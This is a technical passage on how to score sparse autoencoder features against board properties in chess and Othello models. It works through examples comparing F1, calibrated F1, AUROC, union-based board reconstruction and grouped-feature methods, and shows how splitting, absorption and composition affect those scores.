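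The earlier study that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends also found combinations in how the network tracks the board. One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to a4 and both b4 and c4 are occupied, and it shifts the record of b4, c4 and d4 towards "theirs". The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers' best guess was that OthelloGPT relies on many local rules like this one rather than on one general procedure. They also found 610 neurons that each matched a group of patterns making one particular move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99.

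Other evidence indicates that the network also keeps individual squares separate. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports experiments that changed several squares of OthelloGPT's internal board at once by adding the edits for each square. The predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the new board almost without error. Adding the edits should not have worked so well if the network stored the board only as combinations. But the researchers tried many strengths for each edit and applied it at every layer, so the network could have recomputed any combinations from the edited squares.

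The two findings are compatible because OthelloGPT can represent each square separately and also combine squares into patterns, all in the same activations. Some combinations in a dictionary could then come from the network and others from the sparsity penalty.

### How to separate the two explanations

A direct test for a pair of properties is to check whether the network's activation for both is more than the sum of its parts. Let $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{11}$ be the average activation when the pawn and knight are both there, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{10}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{01}$ the averages when only one is there, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{00}$ the average when neither is. The difference

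$$\Delta = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{11} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{10} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{01} + \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{00}$$

is zero if the network simply adds the two facts. A feature for the pair would then be the dictionary's own invention. If $\Delta$ is clearly different from zero, the network represents something extra when the pieces occur together. The positions would have to be similar in other respects, or $\Delta$ might only reflect the opening that usually produces the pair. A linear probe for the pair would not do instead. If a network stores two facts separately, a probe can add them and fire only when the total is high, so it can detect the pair even if the network never combines them.

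Even a clear $\Delta$ would not show that the network uses the combination. To test that, a researcher could remove $\Delta$ from the activations while leaving the separate pawn and knight directions unchanged, and see whether ChessGPT predicts different moves.

Another test would measure how many combinations the sparsity penalty produces on its own. A researcher could take boards from real games and build an artificial activation for each by adding the probe directions of its pieces. These activations would contain no combinations, but the pieces would occur together as often as they do in real games. If a sparse autoencoder trained on them learned as many pair features as one trained on ChessGPT's activations, the penalty would be enough to explain those features.

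In Othello, the shape of the combinations would also help distinguish those the model needs from those the sparsity penalty creates. OthelloGPT learned from random legal moves, so it had no reason to learn favourite openings or strategic formations. The combinations it needs for legal moves lie along straight lines, while those created by the sparsity penalty should depend on how often discs occur together, whether or not they are in line. A researcher could take groups of squares whose discs occur together equally often, some in line and some not, and count how many of each kind have their own feature.

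## What do precision, recall and F1 report in each case?

Precision, recall and F1 come from three counts: how often a feature fires when a board property holds, how often it fires when the property doesn't hold, and how often it doesn't fire when the property holds. These counts can show that a feature misses part of a property, but not whether splitting, absorption or composition is the cause. F1 can also rank a feature that carries no information about the property above one that fires only when the property holds.

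### One knight and four features

Suppose that out of 1,000 positions, 400 have a white knight on f3, 400 have a white pawn on e4, and 200 have both. The table gives the precision, recall and F1 of four possible features as detectors of the knight.

| Feature | Fires in | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean knight feature | 400 positions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of four equal splits | 100 positions | 1 | 0.25 | 0.400 |
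| General feature with 100 positions absorbed | 300 positions | 1 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| Knight and pawn together | 200 positions | 1 | 0.50 | 0.667 |

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write F1 directly in terms of the counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn}$$

Here $tp$ is the number of correct firings, $fp$ the number of false alarms and $fn$ the number of misses. None of the four features has any false alarms, so F1 equals $2R/(1+R)$, where $R$ is recall.

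If $k$ features divide the property equally, each has a recall of $1/k$ and an F1 of $2/(k+1)$. That gives 0.667 for two parts, 0.4 for four and 0.18 for ten. An unequal split can score much higher, because coverage counts only the best feature. If one feature covers 280 of the knight positions and three others cover 40 each, the largest has an F1 of 0.82, which makes the property look almost intact.

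If another feature absorbs a share $a$ of the general feature's positions, the general feature's F1 is $2(1-a)/(2-a)$. Losing a quarter of its positions lowers the knight feature's F1 by only 0.143. The absorbing feature fires in 100 positions, all of which contain the knight, so it has the same precision, recall and F1 as one of the four splits.

The feature for both pieces also scores 0.667 for the pawn. If no other feature in the dictionary scores higher for either piece, this one is the best match for both, and coverage over the two properties is 0.667. The feature perfectly detects the pair, but the pair is not on the list of properties. For this reason, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* warns that a dictionary that faithfully represents the network's activations might have coverage well below 1.

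With slightly different numbers, precision, recall and F1 can't distinguish the three causes. One half of an equal two-way split, a general feature that has lost half its positions to absorption, and the feature for both pieces would each fire correctly in 200 knight positions, miss the other 200 and have no false alarms. Any score that uses only these counts would therefore be the same for all three.

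### What each score leaves out

All four features in the table would seem perfect to a researcher who measured only precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that a common test for neurons also measures only precision. Human raters in this test see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether a description fits them.

The four splits together detect every knight, but a reader who saw only the recall of 0.25 could conclude that the dictionary misses three quarters of them.

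Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both errors with a neuron that fires for pets. They test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a precision of 1, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its recall is only 0.5. The label "dog" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. (They use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

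They then turned this idea into two tests for 18 scoring methods. One removed half of the correct labels at random, which made the concept too narrow. The other doubled the number of labels by adding false ones, which made it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. Precision never fell when they added labels, and recall fell for only 46% of neurons when they removed them. F1 fell for 94% of neurons in the first test and 99.8% in the second.

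F1 therefore detects both kinds of mismatch but does not show which has occurred. Reporting precision and recall separately does show this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest that a feature with one high score and one low score probably represents a subcategory or supercategory of the label, or something close to it in meaning.

Composition can produce either pattern. A feature that fires when the knight or the pawn is present fires in 600 positions, 400 of which have the knight. Its precision is 0.667, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. This F1 is higher than the 0.667 for the feature that requires both pieces, even though a third of the positions where the either-piece feature fires have no knight.

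To tell the causes of low recall apart, a researcher has to examine the positions that the feature misses. If the feature represents both the knight and the pawn, none of the missed positions has a pawn on e4. With splitting, other narrow features for the knight fire in the missed positions. With absorption, a more specific feature fires in them, and its decoder direction includes the knight.

### Why common properties get high scores

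F1 also rewards features that fire too often. A feature that fires in every position has a recall of 1, and its precision is the property's base rate $b$. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

For the knight, with a base rate of 0.4, a feature that always fires has an F1 of 0.571. This is higher than the F1 of any of the four precise splits, even though the feature carries no information about the position. In general, a feature that always fires has a higher F1 than a perfectly precise fragment whenever the base rate is higher than the fragment's recall.

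Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information maximises F1 by firing every time. For the knight, a feature that fires at random has an expected F1 of about 0.31 if it fires in a quarter of positions, 0.44 if it fires in half, and 0.571 if it fires in all of them. Coverage keeps the best F1 for each property, so it will find a feature that fires in every position if the dictionary has one.

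Such features occur, at least in language models. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) report in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dictionary features fire very often. When they removed the directions these features represent and trained new autoencoders, fewer of the new features fired often, so the original ones seem to reflect something in the network's activations. Some of them track position in the text, much as a chess feature could track the move number.

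How much this matters depends on how common the property is. A chessboard has at most 32 pieces, so the average base rate of the 768 piece-on-square properties cannot exceed 32/768, or 4.2%. A feature that always fired would have an average F1 of at most 0.08 on them, far below the 0.41 for the best features from ChessGPT. In Othello, a feature that always fired would score about 0.4, so on a typical square, a precise feature that covered only a quarter of the positions with a disc there would not raise coverage.

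### A test on the random network

Karvonen and colleagues trained both linear probes and dictionaries on their control, the copy of ChessGPT with random weights. They do not publish base rates, so the last column of the table is calculated from the random network's $F_1$ score. It gives the base rate, $F_1/(2-F_1)$, at which a feature that always fires would reach that score.

| Board property | Probe, random network | Best feature, random network | Best feature, trained network | Calculated base rate |
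|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move has a queen | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Castling rights (either side) | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Can give check | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous move available | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Pin | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Fork | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| En passant capture available | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

If White can give check in about 35% of positions, a feature that always fires would have an F1 of 0.52, and the trained network's best feature would score only 0.02 higher. The true base rate could be lower than 35%, because the random network's best feature might score higher than one that always fires, for example by following the move number. The base rate could be higher only if the dictionary had no feature that fires in nearly every position.

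The probes help separate two reasons why a random network can score well. For castling rights, the probe reaches 0.89, so the random network's activations must contain useful information, such as the move number. For the chance to give check, the probe scores 0.19, much less than the best feature, even though the probe has labels and can use all the activations.

This odd result makes sense if the probe predicts "yes" only when its estimated probability is above 0.5, as is usual for such classifiers. If a property holds 35% of the time, a probe with no information about it will always estimate 0.35 and predict "no", for an F1 of zero. Lipton and colleagues show that, for accurate probabilities, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best F1 available. Here that cut-off is 0.26, which is below 0.35, so predicting "yes" every time is best. The cut-off for coverage is chosen to maximise F1,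 while the probe's presumably was not, so the feature's higher score does not mean that it contains more information.

On the trained network, the probe for the chance to give check scores 0.93, so ChessGPT's activations contain this information. The dictionary might have split it among several precise features. With a base rate of 0.35, none of these would affect coverage unless it alone found more than 35% of the cases. However, Karvonen and colleagues also combined all features with a precision of at least 95%, and this gave an F1 of only 0.27, which corresponds to finding about 16% of the cases. There is therefore little sign that the dictionary split the information among precise features, and the feature behind the 0.54 probably fires often and is often wrong.

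En passant captures are so rare that a feature would score near zero just by firing often, so that cannot explain the trained network's score of 0.90.

### From properties to features, and back

To compute coverage, one finds the best feature for each listed property, so coverage measures how many of those properties have a matching feature in the dictionary. One can also find the best-fitting property for each feature to investigate what the features mean. The two directions can give different results for the same dictionary.

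Suppose a dictionary has two features. One matches the knight property with an F1 of 1, the other matches "black bishop on g4" with an F1 of 0.4, and neither has an F1 above 0.4 for the other's property. The average best F1 is then 0.7, whether it is taken over properties or over features. Adding three exact copies of the knight feature leaves the average over properties at 0.7, because the knight property already had a perfect match. The average over features rises to (4 × 1 + 0.4)/5 = 0.88, although the copies match no new property.

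Each direction can therefore double count in a different way. When we start from properties, one feature can be the match for several properties, as the feature for the knight and pawn is. A feature that always fires could be the best match for hundreds. When we start from features, several features can match one property. The 30 features for check that Kutasov and Steinberg examined would make 30 entries in an average over features, whereas coverage includes check only once.

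In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) start from features and measure duplication separately. They built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, with correlations and hierarchies among them, and trained dictionaries of 4,096 features. They paired each feature with the known direction closest to its decoder direction, and computed F1 by comparing when the two were active. A second score, uniqueness, is the number of different directions in these pairs divided by the number of features. In the example with the copied knight features, uniqueness would fall from 1 to 0.4.

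They also report a stricter score in which each known direction can match only one feature, and each feature can match only one direction. An algorithm chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity. Under a rule like this, the feature for the knight and pawn could match only one of the two pieces, and the other would need its own feature.

The best design in their tests reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent directions averaged 0.974. When the researchers allowed more features to be active at once, recall rose and precision fell. The strict score compares directions instead of firing, so it can miss absorption. For example, a general feature with the correct decoder direction has a perfect similarity even if it fails to fire in a quarter of the positions it should detect, and only recall and F1 would reveal those misses.

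In chess, a score that starts from features has another problem, because most features have no property of their own to match. Karvonen and colleagues test 908 properties in dictionaries of up to 8,192 features, so uniqueness in the largest dictionary could not exceed 11%. A feature for something outside the list would get a poor score or a misleading label. If the player to move has a queen in 80% of positions, a feature that always fires would match "has a queen" with an F1 of 0.89, and a researcher might mistake it for a queen detector.

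### Scores that ignore the base rate

Jørgensen and Hansen faced this problem when they labelled features of the language model Gemma 2 with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Some tags are much more common than others, so ordinary F1 scores were not comparable between tags. They used a calibrated version:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,fp + fn}$$

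Here $\pi$ is the property's actual base rate and $\pi_0$ is a reference rate that the researcher chooses. The result is the F1 that the feature would have if the base rate were $\pi_0$ and the feature's recall and false positive rate were unchanged. A feature that always fires then gets the same score for every property.

AUROC, which compares a feature's strength on positions with and without the property, also doesn't depend on the base rate. The next table shows the three scores for the knight example, assuming each feature has the same strength whenever it fires.

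| Feature | F1 | Calibrated F1 ($\pi_0 = 0.1$) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean knight feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General feature with 100 positions absorbed | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
| Knight or pawn | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.833 |
| Knight and pawn together | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Feature that always fires | 0.571 | 0.182 | 0.500 |
| One of four equal splits | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.625 |

Both alternatives score the precise split higher than the feature that always fires. Neither distinguishes between the causes of low recall, because for a feature with no false alarms AUROC is $(1+R)/2$, which depends only on the recall $R$.

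Calibrated F1 is sensitive to the choice of $\pi_0$. Jørgensen and Hansen set it to 0.001 after trying several values. At that setting, a feature that is active on all 400 positions with a knight and on six of the other 600 has a calibrated F1 of 0.17, compared with an ordinary F1 of 0.99. With $\pi_0$ at 0.1, its calibrated F1 is 0.96.

AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it can make a poor match for a rare property look good. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives a formula for F1 that makes the difference clear:

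$$F_1 = \frac{2}{2 + \frac{1}{\text{TPR}}\left[(1-\text{TNR})\,\frac{1-\phi}{\phi} + 1 - \text{TPR}\right]}$$

TPR is recall, TNR is the share of positions without the property where the feature does not fire, and $\phi$ is the base rate. A feature with a TPR and TNR of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.9 at any base rate. Its F1 is 0.88 if the property holds in 40% of positions but only 0.42 if it holds in 4%, because most of the feature's firings are then false positives.

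Whether that drop is a fault depends on the purpose. The paper favors AUROC because it varies less with the base rate, which helps when comparing properties. But someone who sees a feature fire and wants to know how likely it is that the knight is there needs precision, which depends on the base rate.

When a property is very rare, AUROC can be close to 1 even if a feature matches the property poorly. If a property holds in 10 of 1,000 positions and a feature fires in those 10 and 10 others, half of its firings are wrong, but its AUROC is 0.995. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed half of the labels, the version of AUROC that uses a neuron's activity to predict the label fell for only 53% of neurons. The probes in *SynthSAEBench* also score closer to 1 on AUROC than on F1, with averages of 0.9999 and 0.974.

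### AUROC in the Maia-2 study

*Playing Dumb* uses AUROC to choose its dictionaries and to find features that influence play. The network it studies, Maia-2, predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill level, including their mistakes. The researchers wanted to know whether Maia-2 plays worse at low levels because its activations contain less information about the position or because it uses that information differently.

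They trained dictionaries with between one and 16 times as many features as there are activation values (1,024), and kept two with 16,384 features each. Choosing dictionaries by their best AUROC for each of the 93 labelled facts favours those with less splitting and absorption, since both lower that score. But this method would hardly penalise a feature that is too broad for a rare fact.

The researchers then ranked the features for each of 172 other chess concepts, using samples in which the concept was present half the time. AUROC suits these samples because balancing does not change its expected value. Balancing would have raised the F1 of any feature with false positives, and a feature that always fires would have had an F1 of 0.667 for every concept.

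To test whether the top features affect Maia-2's moves, the researchers multiplied the strengths of one to 20 of them by a factor of 2 to 20. The test covered the 71 concepts with enough positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest skill level but finds the best move at higher ones. At the lowest levels, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when the researchers amplified random features. The ranking therefore identifies features that affect play, although a feature can do so without cleanly matching its concept.

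Absorption would limit this method if the researchers amplified only one feature. Amplifying multiplies a feature's strength, so amplifying the general knight feature in the worked example would change nothing in the 100 positions where its strength is zero. To affect those positions, the researchers would also have to amplify the more specific feature that fires there, whose AUROC for the knight is only 0.625.

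## What changes when several features may jointly match one property?

Scores for piece positions rise sharply when several features can jointly match a property. For pieces on squares in chess, the best score that Karvonen and colleagues report is 0.48 with one feature per property and 0.85 with groups of features. A group can combine the parts of a split property, fill the gaps left by absorption, and include features for combinations of pieces. But it also includes the false positives of all its features, and a large group can score well even if none of its features matches the property well.

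### Rebuilding the board from features

Coverage looks at features one at a time, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* points out that it does not consider how much of the board a dictionary captures as a whole. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added a second score, board reconstruction, which has two steps:

1. On 1,000 training games, they compare every feature with every board property. If the property holds in at least 95% of the positions where the feature fires, they label the feature with that property.
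2. On 1,000 other games, they mark a property as present if any feature with that label fires, and as absent if none does.

Let $S_g$ be the set of features labelled with property $g$, and let $\phi_{i,t}$ be feature $i$ as a yes-or-no classifier with cut-off $t$. The prediction for $g$ is then

$$\hat{g}(\mathbf{x}) = \bigvee_{i \in S_g} \phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\bigvee$ means "or". In other words, the group fires on the union of the positions where its members fire. A feature can have several labels, so one that detects a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3 helps to predict both. A feature that finds only 1% of the knights on f3 still gets the label if it is precise enough.

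Suppose three labelled features fire in a position. The first has the labels "pawn on e4" and "knight on f3", the second only "knight on f3", and the third "bishop on c4" and "pawn on e4". The board rebuilt from these labels has a pawn on e4, a knight on f3 and a bishop on c4. If the real board also has a black knight on c6, the rebuilt board has three correct pieces, one miss and no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.86.

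These are the best results for pieces or discs on squares:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction drops to nearly zero on the random networks. A feature that fires in nearly every position can get some coverage, but it cannot be 95% precise for a property that holds in only a small share of positions.

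Reconstruction scores can also differ widely between dictionaries with similar sparsity. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on OthelloGPT, choosing versions with between 184 and 260 active features per position, and the scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Even the sparsest of these dictionaries averaged almost three active features for each of the board's 64 squares, so several features could jointly match the same disc.

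Karvonen and colleagues take the remaining gap between the dictionaries' scores and those of the linear probes as a sign that the dictionaries miss some of the information in the activations. The labelling rule could cause part of the gap, since it ignores every feature below the 95% threshold. Karvonen and colleagues stress that other ways of rebuilding the board might give qualitatively different results. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations could test this. If that probe also scored 0.98 in chess, the dictionary must have kept the information and the labelling rule must have missed it.

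### Why the gap is not a measure of splitting

Part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.85 in the chess dictionaries may come from how the two scores are averaged, so the rise can't be read as the amount of splitting. Coverage gives every property equal weight. Cao and colleagues, who used the released test program, report that reconstruction instead adds up the correct predictions, false alarms and misses over all positions and squares, then calculates a single F1 from the totals. Common properties supply most of these counts and therefore determine most of the score.

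Pooling counts across properties instead of averaging their F1 scores can by itself produce a large gap. Suppose one property holds in 400 positions and another in 10, and each has a single feature with no false alarms. The feature for the common property detects 320 of the 400 positions, for an F1 of 0.89, and the feature for the rare one detects 1 of the 10, for an F1 of 0.18. The mean is 0.54. Pooling gives 321 correct predictions and 89 misses, for an F1 of 0.88. Pooling therefore raises the score by 0.34, even though each property has only one feature.

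The original paper gives yet another formula, which calculates an F1 for each board and averages over boards. Pieces on their starting squares do not count, so a board from the first few moves might have only two pieces to find. If the dictionary misses both but finds 18 of 20 on a later board, the average F1 over the two boards is 0.47, while pooling them gives 0.90. The formula also allows a separate cut-off for each board, which would raise the score slightly if the program did the same.

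In Othello, part of the gap comes from the scoring quirk that seems to limit coverage to 0.667. Correcting for that limit raises the best coverage to about 0.78, which narrows the gap to the reconstruction score of 0.95 from 0.43 to 0.17. The difference in averaging also probably matters less in Othello than in chess, because most Othello squares hold a given player's disc about equally often, whereas some chess placements are thousands of times more common than others.

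The main results of the chess and Othello study give scores for chess pieces of 0.85 for reconstruction and 0.48 for coverage, but an appendix gives 0.67 and 0.41 with no explanation for the difference. The appendix compares individual properties, so its reconstruction score may be an average over properties. That could explain the lower reconstruction score but not the lower coverage score, since coverage is averaged over properties in both places.

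The main results and the appendix may differ because they draw on different sets of trained dictionaries. Grouping raises the score by 0.37 in the main results and by 0.26 in the appendix. A more complicated possibility is that the two tables divide by different numbers of properties. If the main result divided by the 704 properties that can count and the appendix by all 832 combinations of square and state, 0.48 would become 0.41, which fits the coverage scores. The score for the random network should then also fall from 0.11 to 0.09, but it is 0.11 in both tables. The researchers may have calculated it once and used it twice.

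### Which mismatches a union repairs

The example from the previous section illustrates the effect of the rule. Out of 1,000 positions, 400 have a white knight on f3, 400 have a white pawn on e4 and 200 have both. The table shows how well different dictionaries detect the knight.

| Features in the dictionary | Best single F1 | F1 of the union |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal splits | 0.400 | 1 |
| General knight feature with 100 positions absorbed; the absorbing feature | 0.857 | 1 |
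| Knight with pawn; knight without pawn | 0.667 | 1 |
| Knight with pawn | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Knight or pawn | 0.800 | 0 |

Splits are the simplest case, since each part is precise and the parts together cover every knight. Joint matching handles absorption equally well if the specific property strictly implies the general one. A precise feature for a queen on d4 is also a precise indicator that the player has a queen, so it gets that label too and covers the positions that the general queen feature misses because of absorption. If the specific property only usually implies the general one, as when a bishop on g2 usually comes with a pawn on g3, the absorbing feature's precision for the general property might fall below 95%, leaving those positions uncovered.

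A feature that fires when the knight and pawn are both present helps detect the knight only if other features cover the cases where the knight appears without the pawn. The feature that fires for either piece has a precision of 0.667, so the rule discards it and the knight has no detector.

Three of these dictionaries reach a perfect score for different reasons, so we can't tell from a high union score which problem the union rule has repaired. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) describes a worst case, a dictionary with one feature for every possible combination of facts. Each feature has perfect precision for every fact in its combination but very low recall. This more extreme dictionary would also reach a perfect union score. In chess, it would have one feature per board. The union rule would rebuild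 every board the dictionary had memorised, though no feature would stand for an individual piece, such as a knight or a pawn.

### Where a single feature scores higher

For several chess properties, the union does worse than the best single feature. The table gives both scores for the trained network and, in brackets, for the random one.

| Board property | Best single feature | Union |
|---|---|---|
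| Piece on square (average) | 0.41 (0.11) | 0.67 (0.01) |
| Castling rights (either side) | 0.82 (0.65) | 0.98 (0.75) |
| Threatened squares (average) | 0.71 (0.60) | 0.93 (0.73) |
| Ambiguous move available | 0.57 (0.52) | 0.25 (0.00) |
| Can give check | 0.54 (0.52) | 0.27 (0.03) |
| Fork | 0.38 (0.07) | 0.13 (0.00) |
| Pin | 0.33 (0.25) | 0.20 (0.00) |

Karvonen and colleagues explain that few features reach 95% precision for a property such as "can give check". At least one feature has an F1 of 0.54 for it but may be too imprecise to get the label.

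Losing that feature matters little, because its score is only 0.02 above the random network's, while the union's is 0.24 above. The union also has a larger margin over the random network for pins and ambiguous moves. By this measure, the union does better than single features for 13 of the 15 entries in the full comparison. The exceptions are the queen, where the difference is 0.01, and forks.

The features that meet the 95% precision threshold together find only about 7% of forks. The best single feature scores 0.38, which it could reach by finding 31% of forks and being right half the time. A random network scores 0.07, so this feature evidently carries some useful information about forks, but the threshold excludes it.

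For castling rights, the union raises the score by 0.16 on the trained network, which would fit absorption, but it also raises the score by 0.10 on the random network, which has learned nothing about chess. Features that follow the move number or the symbol for castling can be precise for castling rights, and a group of them covers more positions than any single one. The pattern is similar for threatened squares, where the union raises the score by 0.22 on the trained network and 0.13 on the random one. For pieces on squares, however, the union lowers the random network's score.

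### How false alarms add up

Suppose ten features each fire in 100 positions. All ten fire correctly in the same 95 positions, and each also fires wrongly in 5 positions of its own. Every feature has a precision of 0.95, but the group fires in 95 correct positions and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of

$$\frac{95}{95 + 10 \times 5} = 0.655$$

If the property holds in 100 positions, any one of these features has an F1 of 0.95, and all ten together have an F1 of 0.78.

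The loss of precision depends on how the features overlap, and is largest for groups of near-duplicates. If the ten features were parts of a split, each with its own 95 correct positions and 5 wrong ones, the group would have 950 correct firings and 50 wrong ones, so its precision would stay at 0.95. If the features had different correct positions but shared the same 5 wrong ones, precision would rise to 0.995.

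In general, a group of $n$ features that each have a precision of at least $p$ has a joint precision of at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + n\,\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

If each feature has a precision of at least 0.95, the joint precision is guaranteed to be at least 0.655 for ten features but only 0.16 for a hundred. Real groups of features can have much higher joint precision than this. For example, OthelloGPT's reconstruction score of 0.95 would be impossible with a joint precision below 0.90.

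Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* that a lower bar makes the problem worse. They studied the Game of Hidden Rules, in which a player puts coloured shapes into four buckets and a hidden rule determines which moves are accepted. In their version, the rule was one of two assignments of shapes to buckets. Circles, for example, belonged in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. Without being told which rule applied, a small transformer learned to try one assignment and switch to the other after a rejection.

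The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the transformer's activations and looked for features that matched the chosen shape or bucket. For each of these eight concepts, they combined all features with a precision of at least 0.8.

| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

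The groups for buckets have a recall of 1, but nearly half of their firings are wrong, even though each member is wrong at most a fifth of the time. By the formula above, a group needs at least four members for its precision to fall that low. If the transformer uses the four buckets equally often, a feature that always fires would also have a recall of 1, with a precision of 0.25. The groups are only about twice as precise.

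Combining average precision and recall gives an F1 of roughly 0.68 for buckets and 0.75 for shapes, although buckets have the higher recall. Tan and colleagues also summarise each group by the area under a curve of recall against required precision, where buckets score a perfect 1.000. The curve applies the precision requirement to each feature separately, so it does not show the group's false alarms. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that combining features with "or" can hide redundancy.

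The training method may partly explain the perfect recall. The autoencoder's loss included a term for predicting the transformer's choice of move, and the bucket is part of that choice. The loss for the chess and Othello dictionaries had no such term.

### Building a group step by step

Instead of admitting every feature above a bar, one can add features only as long as they improve the match. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do this for image models, with labels such as the colour of a bird's leg or the presence of a car. Their procedure starts with all the images that have the label and repeats three steps:

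1. Choose the feature that best matches the labelled images not yet covered.
2. Add it to the group and remove the images it covers from the list.
3. Stop, and leave out the last feature, if it did not improve the F1 of the whole group. Otherwise continue up to a maximum size, usually three.

With the ten near-duplicates, this procedure would choose one and stop, because the others cover none of the five remaining positions. With four equal splits and a limit of at least four, it would choose all four.

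The choice in the first step need not use ordinary F1. Klotz and colleagues recommend a version that gives more weight to precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

When a search adds features one at a time, later features can add missing cases but cannot remove false alarms. Suppose a dictionary has two features that each match half of the knights and one that matches "knight or pawn". The broad feature has an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for each of the other two. A search by F1 would choose the broad feature first and stop at 0.80 because no knights would be left to cover. With $\beta = 0.5$, which gives precision more weight, the broad feature scores 0.71 and the other two score 0.83 each, so the search would choose those two and reach 1.

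In their experiments, groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features for all four autoencoder designs, and $\beta = 0.5$ usually gave the best results. When they raised the limit to 20 features on the 312 bird attributes, half needed at most five, and very few needed more than ten. They suggest that a dictionary has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many. On the bird attributes, even groups of features scored well below linear probes.

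A better match did not always mean the features responded to the attribute itself. The researchers made pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matching group switched on or off with it. With TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of features active, the match with bird attributes improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to the edited images peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. On edited photographs of everyday scenes, dictionaries with better-matching groups were no more likely to respond correctly.

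Nobody appears to have run this test on groups of features for a board game, but suitable pairs exist for Othello. Cao and colleagues collected, for a different purpose, positions with two legal moves, one that flips a particular disc and one that leaves it alone. A group that detects the disc's owner should indicate different owners after the two moves. The earlier moves are identical, so the group could not pass by tracking the opening or the move number.

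### Groups with weights

Some properties require combining features with "and" rather than "or". Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with a striped belly, which a dictionary might represent with one feature for stripes and one for the belly. Detecting a striped belly requires both features to be active, because their union would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies.

A k-sparse probe can learn such combinations. *A is for Absorption* uses these probes to count splits, but they also work as a way of matching features to properties. The probe predicts that the property holds if

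$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) + c > 0$$

where $S$ contains at most $k$ features and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $c$. Like the encoder of a single feature, it can express "or" and "and" through its constant, and a negative weight means "but not". The feature for "knight or pawn" is useless to the union rule, but a probe could subtract a feature for "pawn without knight" and detect the knight perfectly.

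Weights also solve the problem of the ten near-duplicates. Each false alarm comes from only one of them, so a probe that requires at least two active features has no false alarms and still finds all 95 correct positions. This raises the ten features' joint precision from 0.655 under the union rule to 1.

This flexibility makes the result harder to interpret, because a feature in a k-sparse probe may mean little without the others. A labelled feature in a union is meaningful on its own, since the property almost certainly holds when it fires. As $k$ grows, the probe approaches an ordinary linear classifier on the whole dictionary, which could score well just because the dictionary preserved the information, so low values of $k$ are more informative.

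Klotz and colleagues compared their unions with a related method that uses the strength of each feature and learns non-negative weights. With the same number of features, the unions responded more accurately to the edited images. This comparison doesn't show whether unions would also outperform k-sparse probes, which can use negative weights too.

### Comparing groups with a supervised dictionary

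Makelov and colleagues avoid choosing a rule for combining features by testing whether a few dictionary features can change the network's representation of a fact as well as features built with labels can. They study how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three facts matter for the answer: which name appears once, which appears twice and which of the two comes first.

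For each value of each fact, they build a supervised feature by subtracting the average activation from the average over sentences with that value:

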